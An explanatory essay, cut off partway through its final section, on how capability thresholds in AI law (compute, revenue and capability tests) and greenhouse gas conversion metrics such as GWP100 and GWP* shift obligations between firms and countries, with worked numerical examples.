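# The political stakes of choosing AI capability thresholds

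## What an AI threshold is and how it distributes costs

An AI threshold is a rule that applies legal duties only to AI models or companies past a stated line. The line may be an amount of computation, a test result or a level of general ability. A developer past the line may have to notify a government, test its model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents, while other developers have few or none of these duties. Legislators have mostly used computation so far. The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a 2025 California statute sets it ten times higher, at 10^26.

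Choosing an AI capability threshold is a political decision as well as a technical one, because it determines which companies pay for compliance, how many models a regulator has to examine and how many risky models go unexamined. Climate negotiators have argued for decades over a similar choice, the rate used to convert methane emissions into their carbon dioxide equivalent, because changing it shifts obligations from one country to another.

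### Quantity, value and consequence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity of interest with a set value, and whoever exceeds the value comes under more regulatory scrutiny. A threshold therefore has three parts. In the California statute, the quantity is the computation used to train a model, the value is 10^26 operations, and the consequence is a set of reporting and publication duties. Legislators can change any of the three without changing the others. For example, a law that requires developers to send the government a form above 10^26 operations is very different from one that requires them to obtain a licence above the same value.

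The usual argument for thresholds is proportionality, the idea that a duty should match the risk and the resources of whoever bears it. Bommasani and colleagues give examples from outside AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall short of one coverage test in federal wage law and so are exempt from record-keeping duties. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny under EU law. The wage rule spares small businesses a burden they would struggle to carry, while the bank and platform rules let regulators focus on the few institutions whose failure would hurt many people.

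A threshold also gives companies some certainty, because a company that can measure the quantity can work out for itself whether the law applies. But most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is an abrupt cutoff, so two models just either side of it may be almost identical even though only one brings legal duties.

### How to count training compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's speed then corresponds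 to the car's speed.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide AI models, gives a formula for the total:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the training in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips reach on average. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the figure the Commission assumes for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The chips average 40% of their peak. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the sum is

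10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This 90-day run crosses a threshold of 10^25 on its 29th day but stays below one of 10^26. To reach the higher threshold in the same time, the developer would need a little over 32,000 chips.

A second way to get the total needs no information about hardware. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, again about 3.1 × 10^25. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change whether this model exceeds the European threshold, but a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could have a true total of nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which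 is over it.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. The invented run takes 21.6 million chip-hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) assumes a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which it describes as rather optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $39 million before any salaries or earlier experiments. A compute threshold set high enough will usually not apply to university laboratories and start-ups, because they cannot afford to reach it.

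### Proxies and their two errors

Lawmakers worry about a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers or make a weapon, but they cannot measure that danger before the model exists. Training compute is a proxy for the danger that is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler explain how compute is linked to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is a measure of the errors in its predictions. A model with lower loss tends to be better at practical tasks, and a more capable model tends to pose more risk because people can misuse it for worse purposes and will also rely on it more heavily.

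Training compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities, and those abilities are only loosely related to risk. Abilities sometimes jump while loss declines smoothly, and researchers have seen performance on some tasks fall as models grew. Risk also depends on much besides ability, including how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

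A threshold based on a crude proxy covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models exist and ten are dangerous. A low threshold covers 40 models, nine of them dangerous, so 31 developers pay for unnecessary precautions and the rule misses one dangerous model. A high threshold covers eight models, five of them dangerous, so three developers pay unnecessarily and the rule misses five dangerous models. Raising the threshold spares 28 developers an unnecessary expense and cuts the regulator's caseload from 40 models to eight, but it lets four more dangerous models through. No threshold on the same proxy removes both errors, because moving it exchanges one for the other. To reduce both at once, lawmakers need a measure that tracks danger more closely.

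The two errors also affect different people. When a rule covers harmless models, developers and regulators bear the burden and know it. When a rule misses a dangerous model, the people it eventually harms are unlikely to be at the hearing where legislators choose the threshold.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover low-risk ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Specialised models like this can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them. The paper also counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of writing, and judges that the smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. A threshold of 10^23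 FLOP for all models would have covered many developers for little gain in safety.

Heim and Koessler propose matching the duties a threshold triggers to the quality of the proxy it uses. They would use compute as a first filter that triggers fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the government and assessing the model. The results of the assessment would then determine which expensive safeguards a developer must adopt. This doesn't make compute a better proxy, but it lowers the cost to a developer who is wrongly covered, which is a good reason to look at the duties a threshold triggers before objecting to where it is set.

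### Automatic triggers and rebuttable presumptions

Two laws whose thresholds use the same quantity and the same value can still treat a wrongly covered developer differently. California's threshold applies automatically. The statute (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer falls under the law once it has begun such a training run. The definition includes no way for the developer to argue that its particular model is harmless.

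Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may include arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

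The European design can thus correct both errors case by case. Heim and Koessler support letting providers rebut a classification because compute is such a rough guide to risk. But the design also creates burdens, which fall unevenly. The provider bears the burden of proof, so a company with its own testing staff and lawyers can contest a classification far more easily than one without them. Because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, a small developer there cannot be quite sure of staying outside the law. The Commission also needs people competent to judge the arguments it receives. An automatic trigger avoids these problems, since the developer does one calculation and knows whether the law applies. If the calculation gives an unreasonable result, the developer is stuck with it until the legislature changes the definition.

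### Why the same duty weighs more on a small firm

Much of the cost of complying with an AI law is fixed, meaning it does not grow with sales. A company has to write a safety plan, hire people to test models and set up a way to report incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose these tasks cost $5 million a year, and every firm earns 8% of its revenue as profit before paying for them.

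| Firm (invented) | Annual revenue | Profit before compliance | Compliance cost as share of revenue | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50 million | $4 million | 10% | a loss of $1 million |
| Medium | $500 million | $40 million | 1% | $35 million |
| Large | $5 billion | $400 million | 0.1% | $395 million |

The same bill wipes out the small firm's profit but is negligible for the large firm. Even if the large firm had more models to test and paid $20 million, that would be only 0.4% of its revenue.

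Companies have a stake in where a threshold is set, apart from any view they hold about safety. A large firm may be happy to accept a threshold low enough to cover everyone, because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage, while a threshold that only the largest firms cross puts the disadvantage on them. Advice on thresholds from any company, large or small, therefore deserves the caution due to an interested party.

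California's legislators dealt with the problem by adding a second threshold, based on revenue. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a detailed safety framework. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, chiefly to publish a short report on the model and promptly report serious incidents. Lawmakers who put lighter duties on small firms accept a greater chance of missing a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledges this in the statute's findings. It says there that it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

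A threshold also changes the behaviour of firms near it. Suppose that duties costing $5 million apply to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that each further 10^25 FLOP would bring a developer $1 million in extra profit. A developer that would like to train at 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would gain $3 million by crossing the threshold but pay $5 million, so it does better to stop at 10^26. One that wants to train at 2 × 10^26 would gain $10 million and go ahead. A developer that cares only about profit will therefore not train any model between 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the duties cost $10 million, that gap would extend to 2 × 10^26, and more firms would stay just below the threshold.

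How a firm stays under a compute threshold affects whether the public is protected. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model, which is also less risky to the extent that compute is a good proxy for risk. The public then gets some of the protection the law was meant to provide, but it gets none if the developer builds an equally capable model by methods whose computation does not count toward the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that every definition of compute creates an incentive to design models this way. Firms can also try to avoid revenue thresholds, for example by moving their AI work into a small subsidiary. The California statute guards against this by adding the revenue of affiliated companies to the developer's own.

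### Compute, capability tests and definitions of AGI

Existing and proposed AI thresholds fall into three types, based on the quantity they use. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations, sometimes with a condition on the developer's revenue, as in California. They are convenient because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

A capability threshold is a score or a described level of skill on a test, for instance a test of how well a model finds exploitable weaknesses in software. Such tests measure something much closer to what lawmakers fear, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and somebody has to choose the test and decide what counts as a dangerous result.

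The remaining family of thresholds uses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or of something beyond it. Bommasani and colleagues cite one from the International AI Safety Report, which defines AGI as a still hypothetical system that does at least as well as people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". The quantity is a comparison with people and the value is "all or almost all". The definition does not specify which people, which tasks or who does the comparing, and experts disagree about how to measure AGI. Two regulators could apply it to the same model in good faith and reach opposite answers.

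## How the exchange rate between greenhouse gases moved obligations between countries

Governments can regulate with a measure long before experts agree on it. Since the 1990s, climate treaties have depended on a conversion rate between greenhouse gases that scientists have criticised from the start. The treaties set targets for several gases together, so officials convert each gas into CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide treated as having the same effect on the climate. When the rate for methane goes up, a country with many cattle or leaking gas pipelines has to report higher emissions, while the reported total for a country that emits mostly carbon dioxide barely changes.

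Methane is difficult to convert into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide because the two gases warm the planet differently. A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide while it lasts, but it breaks down after about 12 years, whereas carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries. The warming from methane therefore depends mostly on how much people emit now, and the warming from carbon dioxide on how much they have ever emitted. A single conversion rate cannot reproduce both patterns, so anyone who chooses a rate has to decide which years and which effects matter most.

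### Three formulas for methane

Emissions add gas to the air, which traps more heat and raises temperatures. Higher temperatures then cause harm by raising sea levels and changing rainfall. Scientists can compare two gases by their effects at any of these steps.

The most common formula, global warming potential (GWP), compares the heat trapped over a chosen number of years, H. If M(t) and C(t) are the heating effects that remain t years after someone emits a tonne of methane and a tonne of carbon dioxide, then

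GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ M(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ C(t) dt.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, put methane's global warming potential (GWP) at 84 over 20 years (GWP20) and 28 over 100 years (GWP100) in its fifth assessment report. GWP20 is three times GWP100 because methane has a lifetime of 12 years, so about 80% of the heating it causes over a century comes in the first 20 years, compared with only about 27% for carbon dioxide.

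Global temperature change potential (GTP) compares the two gases one step further along the chain, at temperature, and only at a single future date:

GTP(H) = temperature rise from one tonne of methane after H years ÷ temperature rise from one tonne of carbon dioxide after H years.

The IPCC's 100-year GTP for methane is 4, since almost none of the gas is left after a century. Temperature is closer to what people care about than trapped heat, but harder to calculate. *Metrics for methane emissions* (Moosmann and Herold, 2023), a working paper from the German research institute Oeko-Institut, gives an uncertainty of ±60% for methane's 100-year GTP and ±40% for its GWP100. GTP also depends heavily on the chosen date. Researchers at a UN session in 2014 thought that 40 to 60 years would suit the goal of limiting warming to 2°C better than 100.

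Myles Allen of the University of Oxford and his colleagues developed GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") from 2016 onwards. It compares a lasting rise in the rate of methane emissions to a single large release of carbon dioxide, because the two warm the planet in much the same way. Temperature goes up fairly quickly and then nearly levels off. Suppose a country raises its methane emissions by one tonne of CO2-equivalent a year, measured with GWP100, and keeps them there. Over a century the extra emissions come to 100 tonnes. The original GWP* formula counted all 100 tonnes in the first 20 years, at five tonnes a year, and nothing afterwards. A country's score was therefore five times the difference between its emissions now and its emissions 20 years ago.

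A steady source does go on causing a little extra warming, because the climate adjusts slowly. The scientists therefore revised the formula in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants* (2019), so that three quarters of the weight fell on the change in emissions and one quarter on their current level. This replaced the two fives with 4 and 3.75. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, then multiplied both numbers by 1.13, to match the heat trapped by methane more closely, and got

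GWP* score = 28 × (4.53 × methane emissions now − 4.25 × methane emissions 20 years ago).

According to *Are single global warming potential impact assessments adequate for carbon footprints*, the larger number reflects methane's strong initial effect, and the smaller one reflects how much of that effect fades as the gas breaks down.

### The same methane under four metrics

Consider three invented countries. All the figures below are in millions of tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent a year.

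| Methane emissions | GWP20 | GWP100 | GTP100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 Mt a year | 84 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Up from 0.5 to 1 Mt in 20 years | 84 | 28 | 4 | 67 |
| Down from 1 to 0.7 Mt in 20 years | 59 | 20 | 3 | −30 |

The country with steady emissions has a GWP* score of 28 × (4.53 − 4.25), or about 8. The country with rising emissions has a score of 28 × (4.53 × 1 − 4.25 × 0.5), or about 67, and the one with falling emissions has a score of 28 × (4.53 × 0.7 − 4.25 × 1), or about −30. Under the other three metrics, a country's past emissions make no difference, because each metric multiplies this year's methane by a fixed number.

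GWP* reflects methane's effect on temperature better than GWP100 does. The IPCC notes that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five during its first 20 years. Dwyer (2025), in *What the ‘controversial’ GWP\*, methane metric means for farming emissions*, found that climate experts largely agreed on this part of the science but disagreed about what would happen if governments used GWP* to set targets.

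Timing explains much of that disagreement. Under GWP*, a new source of 1 Mt of methane a year counts as about 127 Mt of CO2-equivalent a year for its first 20 years and about 8 Mt a year after that. Over a century this adds up to nearly 3,200 Mt, slightly more than the 2,800 Mt under GWP100, but about four fifths of it falls in the first 20 years. A country that built up its herds in the 1950s passed through those 20 years before anybody was counting emissions, so each 1 Mt of methane a year from those herds now counts as only about 8 Mt.

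If the country at −30 Mt adds that score to the rest of its emissions, it could cancel 30 Mt of carbon dioxide from its cars and power stations while still emitting 0.7 Mt of methane a year. A high rate such as GWP20 can also let a country keep emitting carbon dioxide. A government that has promised to cut 84 Mt of CO2-equivalent can do so under GWP20 by cutting 1 Mt of methane and no carbon dioxide. Under GWP100 the same methane counts for only 28 Mt, so the government must cut another 56 Mt elsewhere. Moosmann and Herold object to GWP20 mainly for this reason, since the remaining carbon dioxide will warm the planet long after the methane would have gone.

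### How the 100-year figure became the treaty standard

The IPCC introduced the GWP in its first report, in 1990, with values for 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion. In *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021) point out that the panel offered the figures to help governments evaluate their options, and argue that nobody meant them to dictate the outcome. The choice of 100 years partly reflected what scientists then believed. According to Moosmann and Herold, the panel still assumed that carbon dioxide has a lifetime of 100 years. Scientists later dropped the assumption but kept the horizon, reasoning that a shorter one would leave out even more of the effect of long-lived gases.

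The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrialised countries targets for a basket of greenhouse gases, and its parties counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2013 governments raised the value to 25 for developed countries' reports, while developing countries stayed at 21. In December 2018 the negotiators writing the rulebook for the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, adopted the IPCC's newer value of 28 for all parties' reports, starting no later than the end of 2024. Moving from 21 to 28 raises a country's reported methane by a third even if its herds and pipelines have not changed.

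Scientists' objections and negotiators' doubts persisted. The UN climate convention's technical advisory body formally noted that the 100-year GWP (GWP100) has limitations for short-lived gases. It took up the choice of metric again in June 2019 but could not agree, and the climate conference that December postponed the matter again. The Paris Agreement names no metric. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, infer that its drafters had GWP100 in mind, because the studies they relied on used it. Cain and colleagues reply that the parties never agreed to that. They read the 2018 decision as covering how countries report emissions, not how they set targets, and it also allows countries to report other metrics alongside GWP100.

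Moosmann and Herold still recommend GWP100 because nearly all countries have based their Paris targets on it, emissions trading systems use it, and its values have changed little. Switching would mean updating every national target, and they expect it would prompt lobby groups to demand whichever metric makes their own emissions look smallest. Most of these reasons concern the difficulty of changing a standard that everybody depends on, and would apply to almost any metric that had been adopted first. They are good reasons to keep GWP100 for now, but weak evidence that it was the right choice in 1990.

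### Which countries gain from which metric

Rogelj and Schleussner calculated methane emissions per person in 2015 for a group of countries, using GWP100 and the original version of GWP*, in which both coefficients are 5. The table adds columns for GTP100 and for GWP* with the 2021 coefficients, both calculated from their figures.

| Country | GWP100 | GTP100 (calculated) | GWP*, original formula | GWP*, 2021 formula (calculated) |
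|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Australia | 4.8 | 0.7 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | 0.5 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| China | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| European Union (28 countries) | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

*Tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person from methane, 2015.*

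Moving from GWP100 to GTP100 divides the CO2-equivalent value of every country's methane by seven. Countries that emit a lot of methane gain the most, but their order stays the same. GWP* changes the order. Australians emitted four times as much methane per person as the Chinese in 2015, yet Australia has a negative score under GWP* and China a positive one, because Australia's emissions had fallen over the previous 20 years and China's had risen. The European Union's score under the original GWP* formula was negative enough to offset about a quarter of its carbon dioxide emissions. The newer formula makes the results less extreme, and New Zealand's score more than triples, but no country in the table changes sign.

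Brazil's government has favoured GTP in the climate talks, which suits the country because its methane counts as 0.3 tonnes per person under GTP instead of 2.2. In a 2013 thesis from Rio de Janeiro, *The Choice of Multi-Emission Metrics and Implications on International Climate Change Negotiations*, Pinto de Moura used Brazil to measure how much the choice between GWP and GTP changes the apparent impact of sectors that emit a lot of methane or nitrous oxide. GWP* would suit Brazil less well, because the country's methane emissions have been growing.

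A low rate also has a disadvantage for Brazil, because it reduces the credit for cutting methane as well as the amount counted for emitting it. If Brazilian farmers prevent 1 Mt of methane emissions from manure, the country can report a saving of 28 Mt under GWP100 but only 4 Mt under GTP100. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, addressed this problem in a policy brief. *Influência da adoção de diferentes métricas e horizontes temporais* gives manure management as an example of a technology that looks less useful under some metrics. It recommends that the government drop its support for GTP and report farm savings in GWP100, so that farmers' efforts count for more. The better metric for Brazil therefore depends on whether it expects to emit more methane or to cut it.

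Livestock industries have campaigned mostly for GWP*. Cusworth, Brice and colleagues (2022), in *When you wish upon a (GWP) star*, interviewed 28 people in British food and farming, including scientists, civil servants and campaigners, and followed the debate at industry events. Farming unions and meat industry bodies from Britain and New Zealand had written jointly to the IPCC asking it to use GWP*. One interviewee, from an environmental organisation, had compared GWP* with GWP100 on a single dairy farm and found that the farm was close to net zero under GWP* but had substantial emissions under GWP100.

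Cusworth and colleagues put this behaviour in a long tradition. In 1577, peasants in two Polish villages complained to the king that their lords had enlarged the containers used to measure grain dues, and the king ordered the lords to go back to the old size. According to Cusworth and colleagues, the newer development is that people try to influence a measure's design before it is applied to them. An industry's support for GWP* suggests that the industry expects to do better under that metric, but it isn't evidence against the science, which scientists can check for themselves.

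### The grandfathering objection and the reply

Rogelj and Schleussner's main objection to applying GWP* to individual countries is that it amounts to grandfathering, which gives existing emitters a right to continue because they emitted before. A country with large herds can go on emitting nearly as much as ever while GWP* counts little against it. A poorer country that builds up a dairy industry from almost nothing has its emissions counted in full as a new source. In The Irish Times' *Why ‘no additional warming’ is a dangerous climate loophole*, Hannah Daly, a professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, made the same point by comparing a factory that cuts its pollution from 100 barrels a year to 90 with one that starts polluting at 10 barrels a year. Similarly, a country that cuts its methane emissions from 1 Mt to 0.9 Mt a year over 20 years scores about −5 Mt CO2-equivalent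 under GWP*. A country that goes from nothing to 0.1 Mt scores about +13 Mt, although it emits a ninth as much methane.

These scores are accurate about the change in temperature from today, since the first country is now causing slightly less warming than before and the second slightly more. They leave out the warming that the first country's herds caused earlier and that its remaining 0.9 Mt keeps in place. To show how much the scores depend on the baseline, Rogelj and Schleussner replaced each country's own past emissions with other baselines, including an equal share per person of today's global methane emissions and zero, which makes a country answer for all of its methane. With some of these baselines, New Zealand's score rises from 0.9 tonnes per person to more than 40, about five times its carbon dioxide emissions. Cain and colleagues think the zero-baseline version misapplies the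 formula, and Rogelj and Schleussner rebutted this in *Reply to Comment on* (2021). The score is unstable even with the original baseline, since New Zealand's is +0.9 tonnes per person for 2015 but Rogelj and Schleussner get a negative figure for 2016.

Cain and colleagues, who include several of the scientists who created GWP*, answer that the objection confuses a measurement with a policy. GWP* estimates how much a country's methane is warming the planet. Whether the country should also undo its past warming is a question for governments, and they argue that a metric that tracks temperature makes that discussion easier. They compare three sources that each emit one tonne of methane a year. One has done so for decades, one has just started, and one has just come down from two tonnes. GWP100 gives all three the same score, 28 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, although the second is causing rapid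 warming and the third is bringing temperatures down. The version of GWP* they use, with multipliers of 4 and 3.75, gives scores of 7, 112 and −98. Frank Mitloehner, an air-quality specialist at the University of California, Davis, and one of the metric's best-known advocates, adds that GWP* is hardly a free pass because it makes any increase in emissions look so much worse.

Allen also argues that, for consistency, if cattle farmers must undo their past warming, former coal burners should too. People generally call a country climate-neutral once it stops emitting carbon dioxide, even though the carbon dioxide it has already emitted is still warming the planet. A herd whose methane emissions fall by about 3% a decade likewise adds no new warming but leaves its past warming in place.

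The carbon dioxide a power station has emitted keeps warming the planet after the station closes, and removing it would be a separate and costly undertaking. The warming from a herd lasts only as long as the farmer keeps emitting methane, so each year's emissions are a new choice. Cain and colleagues object that treating ongoing methane emissions as avoidable, but a failure to remove carbon dioxide as unavoidable, is a value judgement, and that what counts as avoidable depends on what is feasible. Rogelj and Schleussner note that ways of cutting methane are readily available. If cutting methane is much cheaper than removing carbon dioxide for the same effect on warming, asking more of methane emitters is reasonable. If the costs are similar, Allen's comparison has more force.

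The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Rogelj accepts that GWP* is a good way to translate methane into carbon dioxide, and Allen accepts that no metric determines what a country owes. Unfairness arises when a government uses GWP* with its own past emissions as the baseline and a target, such as net zero, that negotiators wrote with GWP100 in mind. Rogelj told Dwyer that such targets "change meaning entirely" under another metric. To use GWP* fairly, a government would have to negotiate new targets as well.

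### New Zealand's methane target and Ireland's proposal

New Zealand shows how the idea behind a metric can reduce an obligation without any change in official reporting. Nearly half of the country's emissions come from agriculture. Its law required net zero emissions of other greenhouse gases by 2050 and a separate cut in biogenic methane, which comes from animals and waste, of 24 to 47% below the 2017 level. In late 2024 the Climate Change Commission, the government's independent adviser, recommended raising the methane target to 35 to 47%.

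The government had also appointed a panel to work out how large a cut would be enough for the country's methane to cause no additional warming. The panel used a concept similar to GWP* rather than GWP* itself. It found that a cut of 14 to 15% would be enough, provided that the rest of the world cuts emissions enough to stay below 2°C. In October 2025 the government lowered the target to 14 to 24%, which reduced the midpoint of the range from about 36% to 19%. For every million tonnes of methane that New Zealand emitted in 2017, the minimum cut now leaves 0.86 Mt a year in 2050 instead of 0.76 Mt. The extra 0.1 Mt is equivalent to 2.8 Mt of CO2 under GWP100 and 8.4 Mt under GWP20.

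Farming groups praised the decision, while scientists and campaigners criticised it. The law sets a separate target for carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases, so the decision does not oblige New Zealand's drivers or power companies to make up the difference. Either other countries will have to cut more or the world will be slightly warmer.

Greenpeace Aotearoa's *Methane and GWP* (2025) reports that 26 climate scientists wrote to New Zealand's prime minister in June 2025, before the decision. In their view, the approach creates an expectation that "current high levels of methane emissions are allowed to continue". In May 2026 another 42 scientists and academics published University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026), which warns that high-emitting countries and companies may use GWP* and related ideas to justify weaker cuts. Both groups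 objected to how the metric is used to set targets. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026), in which three scientists describe their study, reports that net-zero targets for carbon dioxide must go together with strict methane cuts if peak warming is to stay well below 2°C. A country that only holds the warming from its methane steady is relying on others to make those cuts.

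Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) estimates that 10 billion tonnes of emissions would go uncounted this decade if the world's ten largest meat and dairy exporters all copied New Zealand's approach. Greenpeace commissioned the research and campaigns against the approach, and no one knows whether the ten will follow, so the figure is best read as the size of the possible loophole.

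Ireland is the country most likely to follow New Zealand. Agriculture accounts for 37% of its emissions, and its farming is much like New Zealand's. In December 2024 Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council proposed that the country aim for "temperature neutrality" by 2050, meaning that its contribution to global warming would stop growing. Irish law already required "climate neutrality" by the same year, and the council was offering an interpretation of that phrase, which could reduce what the law requires of farmers without changing its text. Daly asked the climate minister to send the proposal back to the council to check it against the Paris Agreement, and preferred a separate, ambitious target for methane. When New Zealand announced its new target, The Irish Times reported that the Irish minister had not yet decided.

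An international team led by Colm Duffy of the University of Galway studied what happens when countries such as these two adopt temperature neutrality. They concluded that wealthy, high-emitting countries would forgo a large part of the cuts they could make and shift the burden onto others. Daly, a co-author, gives the example of the milk powder that Ireland exports to Africa and Asia. If an importing country started to produce its own milk, its methane would count as new warming, while the established Irish herds that had supplied it would look harmless.

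### A reporting threshold in New York

A change of metric can also decide which businesses a threshold covers. New York State requires facilities to report their greenhouse gases to its environmental regulator, in most cases once they emit 10,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. The UN and the US federal government use GWP100, but New York uses GWP20. *Emission Equivalence Metrics*, a March 2026 Rockefeller Institute note by Maggie DeLessio, gives the example of a hypothetical New York dairy farm that emits 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 150 tonnes of methane a year. The farm's total is below 10,000 tonnes under GWP100 and above it under GWP20.

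- Under GWP20 its total is 3,000 + 150 × 84 = 15,600 tonnes, and it must report.
- Under GWP100 its total is 3,000 + 150 × 28 = 7,200 tonnes, and it need not.

With GWP20, a farm that emits 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide has to report once its methane reaches about 83 tonnes a year. With GWP100, it doesn't have to report until its methane reaches 250 tonnes. The conversion rate therefore matters a lot to dairy farms and landfills, and hardly at all to a cement works or a gas-fired boiler.

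Changing the threshold cannot undo a change of metric. Suppose that New York switched to GWP100 and lowered the threshold to 7,000 tonnes to keep covering DeLessio's farm. A factory that emits 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and no methane would then have to report too, although the state had never meant to cover it and it had been below the old 10,000-tonne threshold under either metric. Legislators who debate only the number can miss this, because 10,000 tonnes sounds like the same rule under either metric.

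The consequences in New York are mild because the farm only has to file reports. If the same total also decided who must buy permits, a switch to GWP100 would save the farm money, and the state would have to collect the difference from others or accept more pollution.

### Five questions to ask of any metric

The methane dispute raises five questions for a legislator choosing a measure or a citizen judging one. They also apply to AI thresholds, although climate scientists can check a metric against temperature and AI regulators have no comparable check.

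1. What harm does the measure stand for? GWP stands for trapped heat and GTP for temperature, while neither measures flooded homes or failed harvests. A measure closer to the harm is usually more uncertain, so its supporters should say how many steps lie between the two and how well they understand each one.

2. Over what period does it count? Methane's weight is 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100. Neither period is the correct one, but a period can be wrong for a purpose. GWP20 gives little help with a goal for the end of the century, because it leaves out everything that carbon dioxide does after the first two decades.

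3. From what baseline does it start? A measure can start from zero, from an equal share for everyone or from each party's own past, and the last of these favours whoever was there first. It also requires records. GWP* needs figures from 20 years ago, and Moosmann and Herold point out that many developing countries have no complete inventories going back to 1990, so they could apply it for only a few recent years or not at all.

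4. Whom would a change add, and whom would it release? The quickest way to find out is to run the old rule and the new one over the same list of countries or companies and see which of them change places. Moosmann and Herold ask anyone who departs from GWP100 to state which sectors or parties benefit. A proposal that comes without such a list leaves opponents to work it out for themselves.

5. Who may revise it, and when? For methane, scientists and governments share the job. The IPCC updates the values, and governments decide whether to adopt them. The IPCC's 2021 report gave 27 for methane from animals and waste, but countries are keeping the older 28 until 2030 so that they can measure progress against their targets on a constant scale. The rules call for a review by 2028 at the latest. National targets have no such protection, and New Zealand's government could replace its own against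 its adviser's recommendation.

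## Choosing what to measure: compute, spending or revenue

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state and international rules for advanced AI. The rules largely agree on developers' duties, such as assessing a model's dangers and publishing a safety plan, but differ on what to govern. Lawmakers can measure the compute used to build a model, the money spent on it or the size of the company that built it, and each measure covers a different set of developers. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to state the outcome they want before choosing a metric, and to keep the power to change both the metric and the threshold.

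### The case for compute

A regulator has to sort models before anyone has tested them. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure for this, because developers have to budget for thousands of chips and so estimate how much compute they will use before they start. A government can then require strong security during training, when thieves might already try to steal the model.

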